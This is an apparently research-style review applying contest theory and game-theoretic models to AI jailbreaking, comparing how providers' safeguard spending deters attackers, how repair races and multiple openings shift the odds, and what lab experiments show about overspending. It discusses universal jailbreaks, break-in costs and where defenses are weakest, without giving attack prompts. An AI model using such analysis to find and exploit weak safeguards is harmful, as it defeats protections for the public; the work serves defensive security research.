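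Kirkegaard (2010), in *Incomplete Information and Rent Dissipation in Deterministic Contests*, models the uncertainty directly, with each side knowing its own stake but only the range of its rival's. Neither side then needs to randomize, because each side's effort rises with its own stake. An attack looks unpredictable to the provider only because it cannot tell which attackers have a large stake. But anyone with a stake now makes some effort, however small, so the prediction of non-entry no longer holds.

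Kirkegaard also finds that when stakes are uncertain, giving one of two equal sides a slight advantage makes both spend more. With known stakes, the stronger side's average spending stays the same and the weaker side's falls. This difference occurs however little uncertainty there is, provided that stakes can range down to zero. The two versions agree when the sides are extremely unequal. The stronger side's average spending then approaches half of the weaker side's maximum possible stake, and the weaker side's approaches zero. The all-pay results for spending are therefore more reliable for a provider with an overwhelming advantage than for one that is only slightly ahead.

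### Data that could separate the models

Provider budgets are a poor way to distinguish the two models. Both predict that a strong provider's spending depends on the attacker's stake and costs, and hardly at all on the provider's own stake. The predicted levels of spending differ by a factor of two, but detecting this difference would require good estimates of $V_A$.

Attack records would be more useful for telling the two models apart. Under Tullock's formula with $r = 1$, everyone with a stake attacks, and attackers with similar stakes and costs spend similar amounts. In the all-pay contest, most never attack, and those who do spend anywhere from almost nothing to their entire stake. An attack in the all-pay contest succeeds half the time for any $k$ below 1, while one in the Tullock contest succeeds 1% of the time at $k = 0.01$ and 9% at $k = 0.1$.

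A fall in the cost of attack would give a cleaner test, because it does not require knowing $k$ exactly. If attack becomes ten times cheaper in the example, the all-pay contest predicts ten times as many attacks with the same average budget. The Tullock contest predicts the same number of attacks, each with more than eight times the budget. Counting serious attacks before and after a new tool appeared, and estimating what each one cost, would show whether their number or their average budget had risen.

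Counting the people who didn't attack is much harder, since nobody keeps a list of those who considered it. Non-entry also has other explanations, because a small fixed cost or competition from other attackers can keep a weak attacker out of a Tullock contest. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (2026) shows that in a three-player Tullock contest, a player stays out if its cost per unit of stake exceeds the sum of the other two players' costs per unit of stake. If the provider is a hundred times stronger than the best attacker, any second attacker more than 1% weaker than the best one would stay out. However, this rule always excludes the same people, whereas in the all-pay contest an attacker may stay out one month and attack heavily the next.

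Effort also comes in whole units, such as a working day or a new account. *Discrete Two Player All-Pay Auction with Complete Information* (2023) studies rivals who can choose only whole units. When the weaker side's stake is worth an even number of units, there can be many equilibria instead of one, but the weaker side still earns nothing on average, as it does when effort varies smoothly, and still sometimes makes no effort if it is weak enough.

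### More attackers and uneven costs

*All-Pay Contests* (Siegel, 2008) extends the model to any number of players, several identical prizes and cost curves of almost any shape. A player's *reach* is the highest score it could choose without losing money if it were certain to win. With one prize, the second-highest reach is the *threshold*, and a player's *power* is what it would earn by winning with a score at the threshold. Apart from special cases such as exact ties in reach, each player's expected payoff is the larger of its power and zero, which can be calculated without working out anyone's strategy.

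If the provider has the highest reach, the threshold is the strongest attacker's reach, so the provider's expected payoff is its stake minus the cost of matching that reach. Every attacker's expected payoff is zero. Weaker attackers don't affect the provider's expected payoff, whether or not they take part. Making part of a hired helper's fee depend on success, rather than paying it all in advance, doesn't raise an attacker's expected payoff.

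Siegel's result means that, in this model, a provider improves its payoff only by lowering the strongest attacker's reach, so safeguards that mainly slow down casual attempts do not help. If the provider makes the first hours of attack more expensive but leaves that reach unchanged, the attacker's break-even condition implies that the provider chooses low levels of defense more often. It saves money on defense but loses exactly the same amount through extra break-ins.

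Who takes part depends on whether the cost curves cross. If they don't, only the two players with the highest reach spend anything, so every attacker except the strongest stays out. This prediction is plainly too strong for jailbreaking. Siegel gives an example with crossing curves in which a third competitor, who needs little effort to reach low scores but a lot to reach high ones, sometimes competes even though its expected payoff is zero. Hobbyists with free evenings and no specialist equipment may be in this position.

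Attackers of equal strength can also all take part. When one strong player faces several identical weaker ones, Baye and colleagues find a range of equilibria, but in all of them the chance that no weaker player competes is $1-k$. With $k = 0.01$, there is a 99% chance of no attack, whether there are two attackers or a hundred. If a hundred attackers behave alike, each attacks about once in 10,000 opportunities.

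The model has a single prize, while any number of people can use a jailbreak. The result still holds if the attackers don't compete with each other, as long as only the first break-in causes the provider a loss. The provider's indifference determines how often attacks of any given size must occur, and extra attackers only divide that frequency among themselves. This doesn't apply to people who attack for fun whatever the odds, so a larger number of attackers may well bring more attacks in practice.

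The provider may also start with some protection, such as refusal training that it has already paid for and would keep anyway. *Colonel Blotto Games with Favoritism* (2021) includes this kind of head start. If the head start exceeds the most the attacker could afford, neither side spends anything more. The same holds in a Tullock contest with $r = 1$, where the attacker's best reply to that much defense is to spend nothing.

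Even a smaller head start makes attacks less frequent but larger. If the provider in the example starts with protection worth 400,000 dollars of attack effort, any attack smaller than that fails. The attacker then attacks 0.6% of the time instead of 1%, and spends between 400,000 and 1 million dollars when it does. The provider gains mostly by saving on defense. Its average extra spending falls from 500,000 to 180,000 dollars, while the chance of a break-in falls only from 0.5% to 0.42%.

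### How much luck the all-pay results can tolerate

An all-pay contest is the limit of a Tullock contest as $r$ grows, but its average spending can arise well before that limit. Kirkegaard reports that, according to *Rent seeking and rent dissipation* (Alcalde and Dahm, 2010), every Tullock contest with $r$ of at least 2 has an equilibrium with the same average spending as the all-pay contest. Luck still matters a good deal at $r = 2$, since a side with twice its rival's effective effort loses one time in five. The result also covers a wider class of success functions, as long as the chance of winning responds strongly enough to effort.

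Earlier, Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, showed that equal rivals have a mixed-strategy equilibrium when R exceeds 2. These papers leave open whether such contests have other equilibria with different spending. Ewerhart (2017), in *Contests with small noise and the robustness of the all-pay auction*, gives conditions under which every equilibrium has the same payoffs and total spending as the all-pay contest.

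For very unequal rivals, there is a gap between the steady Tullock solution, which stops working just above $r = 1$, and Alcalde and Dahm's result, which begins at $r = 2$. In this gap, the provider spends a steady amount, while the attacker randomizes between staying out and one fixed level of attack. To be indifferent between the two, the attacker must break even, so its spending $r\,p_a(1-p_a)V_A$ must equal its expected winnings $p_aV_A$, where $p_a$ is the chance that an attack succeeds. This gives

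$$p_a = 1 - \frac{1}{r}, \qquad \text{chance of an attack} = \frac{k}{(r-1)^{1/r}},$$

where the provider's own best-effort condition supplies the second formula. The table applies this to the example with $k = 0.01$.

| Decisiveness $r$ | Chance of an attack | Spent per attack (dollars) | Provider spends (dollars) | Chance of break-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 9,800 | 980,000 | 1% |
| 1.1 | 8.1% | 91,000 | 737,000 | 0.74% |
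| 1.5 | 1.6% | 333,000 | 529,000 | 0.53% |
| 2 | 1% | 500,000 | 500,000 | 0.5% |

Most of the change happens between $r = 1$ and $r = 1.1$. The last row has exactly the all-pay averages, but the provider doesn't randomize, which removes the least believable part of the all-pay equilibrium. When the provider is much stronger, a contest only slightly more decisive than a raffle is enough to produce rare, heavy attacks, so they don't require a contest without luck.

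The two models still differ on some policy questions. A limit on what each side may spend can raise total spending in a two-player all-pay contest, because it stops the favorite from spending more than the underdog is willing to match. Fang (2002), in *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying*, shows that this effect does not occur in the raffle.

### Whether a jailbreak is a threshold or a matter of luck

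The best argument for the all-pay rule is that a finished universal jailbreak works reliably. Davies reports that his team found one for every leading model it tested, which suggests that attackers succeed once their effort passes some threshold. The consequences can also be all-or-nothing, since a single reported jailbreak took Fable 5 off the market for nearly three weeks.

Safety testers have also begun to quote a price for breaking each model, which makes most sense if there is a spending threshold. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the cost of a universal jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold across four models, and that FAR.AI's testers found none for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated 14,000 dollars. But a failed search is weak evidence of a threshold, because a lottery with poor odds would often produce the same result.

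Chance affects individual answers, because a model can respond differently to the same request. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found that repeating requests appeared to succeed 100% of the time when any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success. The figure fell to 50% when another AI model graded the answers, and to about 42% in an informal review by hand. It is unclear how much of this success is due to chance. Safeguards may block harmful answers only some of the time, or more attempts may just produce more incoherent answers that the grader wrongly counts as successes. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts also reversed the ranking of two attacks in the study, so a measured success rate is an unreliable basis for estimating $r$.

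The choice between the raffle and the all-pay contest depends mainly on whether a little effort is worth anything. If every attempt has the same small chance of success, an attacker can sensibly stop after a few, which produces the steady, small attacks of the raffle. If an attacker has to get past several layers at once, half the work may gain nothing, so it makes sense either to commit heavily or to stay out. The raffle is therefore probably the better model for an attacker who wants one forbidden answer, and the all-pay contest for one who wants a universal jailbreak.

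Plotting success against spending would not show whether a contest is all-pay or partly decided by luck. Even in a pure all-pay contest, an attacker's chance of success rises gradually with effort when the level of defense is unknown. A better test would have several equally skilled teams spend the same amount attacking one unchanged version of a model. If there is a threshold, nearly all the teams should succeed or nearly all should fail. Mixed results would suggest luck, although some of that luck would come from which ideas each team happened to try first.

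## Models in which the provider moves first or has many openings to guard

The Tullock and all-pay equilibria assume that both sides choose their efforts simultaneously. In practice, a provider deploys safeguards and attackers then respond. Dixit's *Strategic Behavior in Contests* (1987) showed that the order matters when rivals are unequal. A favorite who can commit to an effort in advance chooses more than it would in a simultaneous contest, and an underdog who can commit chooses less.

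### The price of deterrence

Suppose the provider chooses $e_D$ first and the attacker sees it. The provider can then predict the attacker's best response to every level of defense and pick the level that costs it least overall. Let $y$ be effective defense as a fraction of the amount that makes attack pointless, so $y = θe_D/(V_A/c_A)$. In a Tullock contest with $r = 1$, the attacker's best response leaves a break-in chance of

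$$p = 1 - \sqrt{y}.$$

Full deterrence ($y = 1$) costs $c_D V_A/(θc_A)$, the ceiling on the provider's spending in the simultaneous contest, which equals $kV_D$. The provider's spending plus its expected losses therefore come to

$$V_D\,(ky + 1 - \sqrt{y}).$$

Close to $y = 1$, raising $y$ by one percentage point costs the provider $k$ percent of its stake and reduces its expected loss from break-ins by half a percent of that stake. The reduction is larger at lower levels of defense. So if $k \le 1/2$, extra defense saves more than it costs until the attacker gives up, and full deterrence is the provider's best choice. If $k$ is above $1/2$, the provider stops at $y = 1/(4k^2)$ and the attacker breaks in with probability $1 - 1/(2k)$.

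*Stackelberg Rent-Seeking* (Linster, 1993) was the first to analyze sequential Tullock contests between rivals with unequal stakes. *Sequential Contests with Incomplete Information* (Brookins, Matros and Tzachrista) shows that the follower stays out if its stake is at most half the leader's. *An experimental investigation of asymmetric contests* (Fonseca, 2007) finds that the follower also drops out once the leader is twice as able. The two results agree because differences in stake and in ability both enter through $k$.

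The table compares the two orders of play for a provider with 100 million dollars at stake. Total cost means spending plus expected losses.

| $k$ | Provider spends, both at once | Provider spends, moving first | Break-in, both at once | Break-in, provider first | Total cost, both at once | Total cost, provider first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 980,000 | 1 million | 1% | 0% | 1.97 million | 1 million |
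| 0.1 | 8.3 million | 10 million | 9% | 0% | 17.4 million | 10 million |
| 0.5 | 22 million | 50 million | 33% | 0% | 56 million | 50 million |
| 1 | 25 million | 25 million | 50% | 50% | 75 million | 75 million |
| 10 | 8.3 million | 2.5 million | 91% | 95% | 99.2 million | 97.5 million |

In the running example with $k = 0.01$, the provider roughly halves its total cost by adding about 20,000 dollars to its budget. If the attacker's spending were fixed at 9,800 dollars, the extra 20,000 would reduce expected losses by only about 19,300. But when the attacker can see the extra defense and respond to it, the same money removes the whole expected loss of 990,000 dollars.

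The last row shows Dixit's underdog, here a provider far weaker than its attacker. The provider gains a little by committing to a small budget, because the attacker then cuts its own spending from 83,000 to 47,500 dollars.

Deterrence can justify very large budgets. Bono recounts that Gordon and Loeb's standard model of security investment, in which attackers don't respond to defense, caps investment at $1/e$, or about 37%, of the expected loss. Here, a provider with $k = 1/2$ chooses to spend half its stake.

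Spending slightly too little to deter the attacker is also expensive. A provider that spends 900,000 dollars when deterrence takes 1 million saves 100,000 but faces a 5% chance of a break-in, for an expected loss of 5.1 million. If the attacker's stake is at all uncertain, spending too much is much safer than spending too little.

*Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) extends Dixit's analysis to identical rivals who move in several stages, some of them at the same time. It proves that earlier movers always do better than later ones, even when they don't move alone, because they have an added reason to put in effort, which is to discourage later movers.

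### Deterrence when luck matters less

In an all-pay contest, a provider that moves first also buys $V_A/c_A$ units of effective defense, and the attacker stays out. With $k = 0.01$ this costs 1 million dollars. Moving first removes the break-ins but leaves the provider's total cost the same as when both sides move at once. Konrad and Leininger (2005), in *The Generalized Stackelberg Equilibrium of the All-Pay Auction with Complete Information*, prove this for any number of rivals whose unit costs stay level or rise with effort, as long as the rivals can be ranked from strongest to weakest.

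They also find that the strongest player does best by moving last. If the provider could see an attacker's bid and outbid it, no attacker would bid, and the provider would win without spending anything. The gain from moving last is tiny in the Tullock contest. With $k = 0.01$ and $r = 1$, moving second instead of first lowers the provider's total cost from 1 million dollars to 997,500 dollars. A provider that watches for suspicious accounts and tightens its safeguards in response is partly a second mover, but this helps only if it detects an attack before the attack succeeds.

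The result that moving first saves no money is special to contests without any luck. For a general $r$ above 1, the price of full deterrence is

$$kV_D \cdot \frac{(r-1)^{(r-1)/r}}{r}.$$

For $r$ between 1 and 2, this is the amount that a strong provider already spends in the simultaneous contest, which leaves the attacker indifferent between attacking and staying out. A provider that moves first has to spend only a dollar more to keep the attacker out. In the running example, the amount is 737,000 dollars at $r = 1.1$ and 500,000 at $r = 2$, in each case about half the total cost of the simultaneous contest. Beyond $r = 2$ it rises again, to about 720,000 at $r = 10$ and back to 1 million in the all-pay limit. So under either model, a provider facing a moderately decisive contest has good reason to commit early.

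### Whether attackers can see the defense

Deterrence requires the attacker to know that the defense is strong. Morgan and Várdy (2005), in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, show that any cost of observing the defense, however small, can remove the deterrent effect. Suppose the attacker has to pay one dollar to learn how much the provider has spent. In equilibrium the attacker can work out the provider's best choice without looking, so it never pays the dollar. But a provider whose spending nobody checks has no reason to spend the extra 20,000 dollars, so the outcome is the same as in the simultaneous contest.

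The conclusion reverses if the attacker observes how well the defense works instead of how much effort went into it. The first mover then keeps its full advantage, provided that looking is cheap enough. Morgan and Várdy compare this with a long jumper who sees how far a rival jumped but not the effort. Luck affects the distance, so the jumper learns something by looking even when the rival's effort is predictable.

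Jailbreaking is probably closer to a contest in which the provider moves first and attackers respond to what they observe. Outsiders don't know a provider's safeguards budget, but they can test the model, and within a conversation they see each reply before writing the next request. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) treats the defender as the leader in these exchanges for that reason. Published test results, such as FAR.AI's leaderboard, make safeguards even easier to observe. Throttling and bans, which make weaknesses harder to find, therefore have a hidden drawback, because they also make it harder for an attacker to discover that there are none worth finding.

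Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, objects that Morgan and Várdy let a player see the rival's effort only perfectly or not at all. In Pelosse's model, the follower can buy a more or less precise signal of the leader's effort. If the leader is the favorite and randomizes its effort, the follower has something to learn, and the leader ends up better off than if the follower saw everything. But the leader has to stick to the random draw, for example by handing the decision to a trusted party, and it is hard to picture a provider doing that with its safeguards.

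The commitment must also last. A provider cannot recover what it spent on training a classifier, but it can loosen the classifier later if too many customers complain about false positives. Attackers who expect the provider to loosen it have a reason to wait.

### Attackers with different stakes

A provider rarely faces one attacker with a known stake. Brookins and colleagues solve the case in which the first mover knows only the range and distribution of its rival's stake. Suppose the attacker's stake is equally likely to be anywhere from almost nothing to 2 million dollars, with the other figures as before. The average stake is still 1 million, but the provider now spends 1.92 million, nearly twice as much. It spends enough to deter almost every attacker in the range because underestimating one with a large stake is costly.

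The provider never deters every attacker. As defense approaches the level that would stop the strongest possible attacker, the number of attackers left to deter shrinks to zero, so each of the last dollars spent would prevent less than a dollar of losses. In this example, the strongest 4% of attackers still attack, and the strongest of them succeeds about 2% of the time.

The result is much less reassuring if a few attackers are far stronger than the rest. Suppose 99 in 100 potential attackers have a stake of 1 million dollars and the last is a state program with a stake of 50 million. The provider still does best to spend 1 million dollars on defense, which stops all the ordinary attackers, but the state program then breaks in 86% of the time. Because the state program is only one case in a hundred, the provider's expected loss from it is about 860,000 dollars, and another dollar of defense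 would reduce that loss by only about seven cents.

This calculation uses the same $V_D$ for every break-in, although a state program would probably do far more harm than a hobbyist. A record of very few attacks may therefore show only that a provider has deterred the attackers who are cheap to deter, not that it is ready for the others.

### A race to find the weakness first

The value of a jailbreak depends on how long it keeps working. Majumdar and Chavan model this as a race between the provider and an attacker to find a weakness in the AI model. If the provider finds it first, it fixes the weakness before it can be exploited. If the attacker does, the jailbreak works until the provider repairs the weakness.

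The provider commits in advance to two rates, a rate $m$ at which its testing discovers weaknesses and a rate $w$ at which it repairs a break, so that the average repair takes $1/w$ days. The attacker sees both and chooses its search effort $e_A$, each unit of which discovers the weakness at rate $λ$. With exponentially distributed search times, the attacker wins the race with probability

$$p = \frac{λe_A}{λe_A + m}.$$

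This is the Tullock formula with $r = 1$ and $θe_D = m/λ$. If a working jailbreak brings the attacker $v$ dollars a day and costs the provider $L$ dollars a day, the stakes are $V_A = v/w$ and $V_D = L/w$. (Majumdar and Chavan use $r$ and $θ$ for other quantities.)

The attacker's best choice is to do nothing when

$$m\,w \ge \frac{vλ}{c_A}.$$

Only the product of the two rates matters. Suppose that each extra searcher costs an attacker 10,000 dollars and has a 1% chance per day of finding the weakness, and that a working jailbreak earns 20,000 dollars a day. The right-hand side is 0.02. A provider that takes 10 days on average to repair a break has to find weaknesses within 5 days to deter the attack. If it repairs breaks in one day, it can take 50 days to find weaknesses.

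If $κ$ is the cost of raising the provider's discovery rate by one unit, the attacker's relative strength is

$$k = \frac{vλκ}{c_A L}.$$

The repair rate doesn't affect which side is stronger, because faster repair shrinks both stakes in the same proportion. Faster repair does lower the price of deterrence, $kV_D$, because a break that lasts half as long is worth half as much to the attacker.

Majumdar and Chavan hold the repair rate fixed and find three investment regimes for a provider that already has some discovery capability. If more capability is cheap ($k \le 1/2$), the provider buys exactly enough to deter the attack. At intermediate prices it buys some, but the attack continues. When more capability is expensive, it buys nothing and accepts the risk. The price at which it stops buying depends on how much capability it started with. For example, a provider that already has a quarter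 of the capability needed for deterrence buys nothing once $k$ reaches 1.

A provider that can invest in both discovery and repair will deter the attack if either is cheap enough. The best mix changes as attacks become cheaper. In one of the paper's numerical experiments, which uses arbitrary units, an attack costs an eighth of its baseline price, and the provider does best to put all its new money into repair. The expected time that a jailbreak stays open is then 0.30, compared with 0.79 for a provider that can invest only in discovery, and the total cost is 4.10 instead of 6.57. When an attack costs 0.6 of the baseline, both providers deter it, at a cost of 2.58 for the one that can invest in both and 3.40 for the one limited to discovery. These figures illustrate the mechanism and don't come from real attacks, but they suggest that providers should shift money toward repair as AI tools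 make searching cheaper.

A 2024 paper by Ebel and Mitra on cybersecurity investment distinguished the spending that would deter an attacker from the spending that is best for the defender, and analyzed a "price of deterrence." Majumdar and Chavan credit them with that distinction and add another, between investing in finding weaknesses and investing in repairing breaks. Treating these investments separately shows when a provider should accept that some attacks will succeed and concentrate on ending them quickly.

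### Whether repair ever finishes

A single race leaves open whether a provider could eventually fix everything. Majumdar and Chavan cite a proof by Vassilev that no fixed set of guardrails can block every possible attack, but providers keep updating theirs. Suppose there are $N$ possible jailbreaks, and in each round of testing every unfixed one has at least a chance $ε$ of discovery. If repairs always work and always last, the probability that any jailbreak remains after $t$ rounds is at most

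$$N(1-ε)^t.$$

The chance that any jailbreak remains unfixed falls to zero, so the provider is certain to fix them all eventually. With 1,000 jailbreaks and $ε = 1\%$, it can be 95% sure of having done so after about 990 rounds. With a million jailbreaks, it needs only about 1,680 rounds.

The assumption behind these figures is generous because it makes testing a million jailbreaks no harder per jailbreak than testing a thousand. If each round instead tests one jailbreak picked at random, fixing 1,000 of them one at a time takes about 7,500 rounds on average. If they fall into 10 families of 100, and each repair fixes a whole family, the average drops to about 29 rounds. How well a repair generalizes can therefore matter far more than how fast the provider tests.

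The guarantee weakens if new attacks keep appearing, for example because a model gains new tools or can read longer documents. Each jailbreak still gets fixed eventually, but there may never be a day when all of them are fixed. An attacker needs only one that works today, so fixing each one eventually offers little protection against someone who keeps searching.

Whether repairs last matters more than whether they work the first time. Majumdar and Chavan show that a repair that sometimes fails only delays completion, as long as the failure doesn't undo earlier repairs. But repairs can also be lost, because later training can disrupt a model's safety behavior. Suppose each round fixes 10% of the open jailbreaks and reopens 1% of the fixed ones. The provider then never finishes, and in the long run about 9% of the jailbreaks are open at any moment.

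They propose keeping a growing list of known attacks and a list of harmless requests, and releasing an update only if it blocks every listed attack and no listed harmless request. They wrote a small demonstration in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. This check guarantees protection only against the listed attacks, and an attacker can reword one of them. If a model answers differently each time, blocking an attack in one retest is also weak evidence that the model will block it again.

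### One opening among many

In the models so far, the provider has one opening to guard. In 2007, Clark and Konrad analyzed the harder case in which the defender has to win on every front and the attacker on only one. In 2022, Iliaev, Oren and Segev applied Tullock contests to firms with several digital assets.

Suppose a model has $N$ separate openings, each one a Tullock contest with $r = 1$, and a break-in at any of them costs the provider its whole stake. An extra hour at one opening matters only if all the others hold. This reduces the value of the hour to both sides in the same proportion, so the odds at each opening are still $k$, and

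$$p = 1 - \frac{1}{(1+k)^N}.$$

If the provider moves first, it has to put the full deterrent amount at every opening, because the attacker would go to any weaker one. This costs $NkV_D$, and it is the provider's best choice only if

$$k \le \frac{1}{N+1}.$$

The table applies this to the running example, in which the provider is a hundred times stronger than the attacker.

| Openings | Break-in, both at once | Total cost, both at once (dollars) | Total cost, provider first (dollars) |
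|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.97 million | 1 million |
| 10 | 9% | 18.4 million | 10 million |
| 50 | 39% | 69 million | 50 million |
| 100 | 63% | 99.6 million | 99.6 million |

With 100 openings, an overwhelmingly strong provider does hardly better than if it did not defend at all. With more than 101, it would rather give up than play the equilibrium in which both sides choose fixed efforts simultaneously, so that equilibrium no longer exists. Having many openings to guard can therefore cancel the provider's entire advantage in stakes and costs.

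The outcome depends on the rule that a single loss is fatal. *Strategically revealing intentions in General Lotto games* (2021) also models a contest on several fronts, but each side adds up the values of the fronts it wins. It finds that a weaker player never gains by committing resources in advance if both sides place the same value on each front, but sometimes does if they value the fronts differently. The additive version suits a provider that suffers separate, limited losses in different areas of misuse, while the one-loss version suits a universal jailbreak or a single scandal that takes the product off the market.

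The calculation also assumes that each opening needs its own defense, but many safeguards protect several at once. For example, a classifier that screens answers does so however the attacker phrased the request. If one investment fully covered all ten openings, the price of deterrence would fall from 10 million dollars back to 1 million.

### Sharing information between openings

Bono makes this kind of sharing central to the model of attackers who wear down defenses. Bono compares how much one more unit of attack investment raises the chance of a break-in with how much one more unit of defense lowers it. Before either side has invested anything, the ratio of the two effects is

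$$R_0 = \frac{αN^ρ}{δ_0 s\,(1 + γ(N-1))}.$$

Here $α$ is how much the first unit of investment boosts an attack. $δ_0$ is the effectiveness of defense before any erosion and corresponds to $θ$, and $s$ is the amount of monitoring information the provider can process. The exponent $ρ$ is how thinly that capacity spreads as openings multiply, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (split equally among them), and $γ$ is the extent to which information from one opening helps guard another. If $R_0$ is below 1, the first unit of defense has more effect than the first unit of attack.

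Take $N = 10$, $α = 1$, $δ_0 s = 2$ and $ρ = 1$. Without shared information, $R_0$ is 5, so attack investment is five times as effective as defense investment. With full sharing, $R_0$ is 0.5, the same as for a single opening. The two sides break even at $γ = 0.44$. In this example, partial sharing with any $γ$ above one half keeps $R_0$ below 1 however many openings there are.

Extra openings do harm because of $ρ$. If they don't thin out processing capacity at all, $R_0$ stays at 0.5 even without any sharing. Bono argues that $ρ$ is close to 1 when human analysts' attention is the bottleneck and lower when automated systems do the work. Extra openings may therefore harm providers that monitor conversations mostly with AI less than the headline example implies.

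Bono describes full sharing as completely neutralizing the attacker's advantage from having many openings, which is true of $R_0$ but not of the chance of a break-in. If each of ten openings independently holds 95% of the time, the attacker still gets through somewhere 40% of the time. Sharing makes defense spending worthwhile again, but each extra opening still raises the chance of a break-in.

$R_0$ is also a poor guide to who is ahead once the contest is under way. The ratio rises as the provider invests, partly because defense has diminishing returns and partly because the attacker has more defense to erode. For a single opening with $δ_0 s = 2$, the ratio starts at 0.5 and reaches 1 when the provider has invested half a unit, even if attackers can't erode any defense. Bono calls it a local diagnostic for this reason.

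The paper's results on the number of openings follow exactly from the formula, but Bono's proposition that there is at most one equilibrium in which both sides invest is less secure. It requires that defenses not erode too fast, and its proof inserts the defender's best reply into the attacker's payoff before finding the attacker's best choice. This treats the attacker as moving first, so the proof doesn't establish the result for the simultaneous contest that the paper describes. A further proposition is that spending converges to the equilibrium from any starting point, but it assumes that there is only one equilibrium. If both propositions hold, a provider that invests late ends up in the same position as one that invests early, but suffers more break-ins on the way.

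Bono also argues that sharing can change the kind of attack. A complicated attack through many openings is more powerful but leaves more traces, so a provider that connects those traces can push attackers toward simpler methods. The proof that a tipping point exists assumes most of its conclusion, namely that complicated attacks are worthwhile when the provider connects no traces and not worthwhile when it connects them all. Bono expects an attacker with a very large stake to change methods rather than retreat.

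### Attackers who choose among providers

Many attackers don't care whose model they break. Suppose an attacker with 1 million dollars at stake can attack either of two equally useful models. If one provider spends 400,000 dollars on defense and the other spends 410,000, the attacker can expect a profit of about 135,000 dollars from attacking the first and 129,000 from attacking the second, so the attacker chooses the first. By spending 10,000 dollars more, the second provider avoids a 37% chance of a break-in. The public gains almost nothing, because the same attack is made on the first provider instead.

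Bono argues that such diversion leads to too much private defense, because every defender pays to avoid being the next target. He bases this on an analogy with earlier work on network security and doesn't derive it from a contest with several defenders. The argument probably holds only for attackers who are too strong to deter. In the example, the two providers outbid each other until both spend 1 million dollars, at which point attacking either one is unprofitable. Each would have chosen that amount on its own, so none of the money is wasted. If no provider finds deterrence worth its price, the same bidding only determines which provider is attacked.

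Attackers also weigh what a break-in is worth, and Bono notes that a valuable target with moderate defenses may attract them more than a weakly defended one with little to offer. An attacker who needs the most advanced AI capabilities may have only one or two models to choose from. Most others can pick the model that is easiest to break, and the difficulty varies widely between providers. When any of several models could assist a harm, the public's protection depends on the least protected one, so the industry as a whole faces the same problem as a provider with many openings.

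Bono also claims that groups of defenders share too little information. A provider that reports a new jailbreak to its rivals helps all of them but receives only a small part of the benefit, so it has too little reason to report it. Bono again takes this from the standard economics of public goods without proving it. The incentive may be even weaker between AI companies that compete for the same customers, since a provider that keeps its knowledge to itself leaves its rivals as easier targets than itself.

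## Laboratory and field experiments on how people behave in contests

Deterrence works only if an attacker who faces a strong defense recognizes that attacking isn't worthwhile, and stops. The Tullock and all-pay equilibria also assume that both sides calculate correctly and care only about the prize and the cost. Economists have tested these assumptions since the 1980s, mostly by having students compete for small sums. As Sheremeta (2018) explains in *Experimental Research on Contests*, researchers who study real competitions usually observe only performance, which depends on effort, ability and luck. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the stakes and sees exactly what everyone spends.

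### How much people overspend

In the first laboratory test of Tullock's raffle, Millner and Pratt (1989) had pairs of people compete for 8 dollars. Each person would spend 2 dollars in equilibrium, but participants spent significantly more on average, and individual amounts varied widely. Most later experiments use a similar design, in which participants receive a budget each round, choose how much of it to spend on winning, and keep the rest.

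Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, compares 30 experiments on raffles between equal rivals. In 28 of them, people spent significantly more than the equilibrium amount. The median excess was 72%, and the excess in those 28 ranged from 10% to 256%. Larger groups overspend more. In an experiment by Lim and colleagues, the excess was 30% with two players, 61% with four and 230% with nine, so the groups of nine together spent almost three times the value of the prize.

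Sheremeta estimates that two players whose budgets equal the prize would overspend by about 22%, but this looks like an arithmetic slip. *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments* (Chowdhury and Marini, 2024) reprints the same regression, which gives 43% for two players and 22% only if the number of players is set to one.

Chowdhury and Marini also reanalyze the data and find that the excess is about 45 percentage points higher when people play only once, which suggests that experience reduces it. They warn that their method falls short of good practice for a meta-analysis because it gives every experiment the same weight, regardless of size or precision.

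The size of the budget also affects spending, although it changes the equilibrium only when it is too small to pay for the equilibrium effort. In the reanalysis, overspending is highest when the budget is about 1.4 times the prize. Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam tested the effect of budget size directly in *The Effects of Conflict Budget on the Intensity of Conflict* and found that spending rose between the low and medium budgets and fell between the medium and high ones.

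In rank-order tournaments, where each person's performance is effort plus luck and the best performance wins, people spend roughly what theory predicts rather than overspending. In *A survey of experimental research on contests, all-pay auctions and tournaments*, Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta (2015) suggest several possible reasons, including that a person who makes no effort can still win. A person who makes no effort can also win under Hirshleifer's difference form.

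### Why people spend too much

One explanation for overspending is that people make mistakes, and a larger budget leaves more room for expensive ones. Sheremeta tested this with groups of four competing for a prize of 120, where the equilibrium is to spend 22.5 each. With a budget of 60, random choices would average 30, and the actual average was 29.3. With a budget of 40, random choices would average 20, and the actual average was 21.0. Both results are close to random play, although an average cannot show whether individuals chose at random. In the 2013 comparison, the two experiments that found no significant overspending also had budgets well below the prize.

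People may also enjoy winning for its own sake. At the end of another experiment, Sheremeta offered participants a contest with a prize of zero, so any money they spent was lost. More than 40% still spent something, and those who spent more had also tended to spend more when there was money to win (the correlation was 0.31). Dechenaux and colleagues point out that confusion could produce the same correlation, since someone who misjudges a worthless prize may also misjudge a valuable one.

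Attitudes to risk explain less of the overspending. Millner and Pratt found in 1991 that more risk-averse participants spend less, so risk aversion would push spending below the equilibrium for people indifferent to risk. A later explanation is impulsiveness. People who do badly on a short quiz with tempting wrong answers tend to overspend, and Sheremeta suggested in a 2018 review that impulsiveness may be one of the most important factors.

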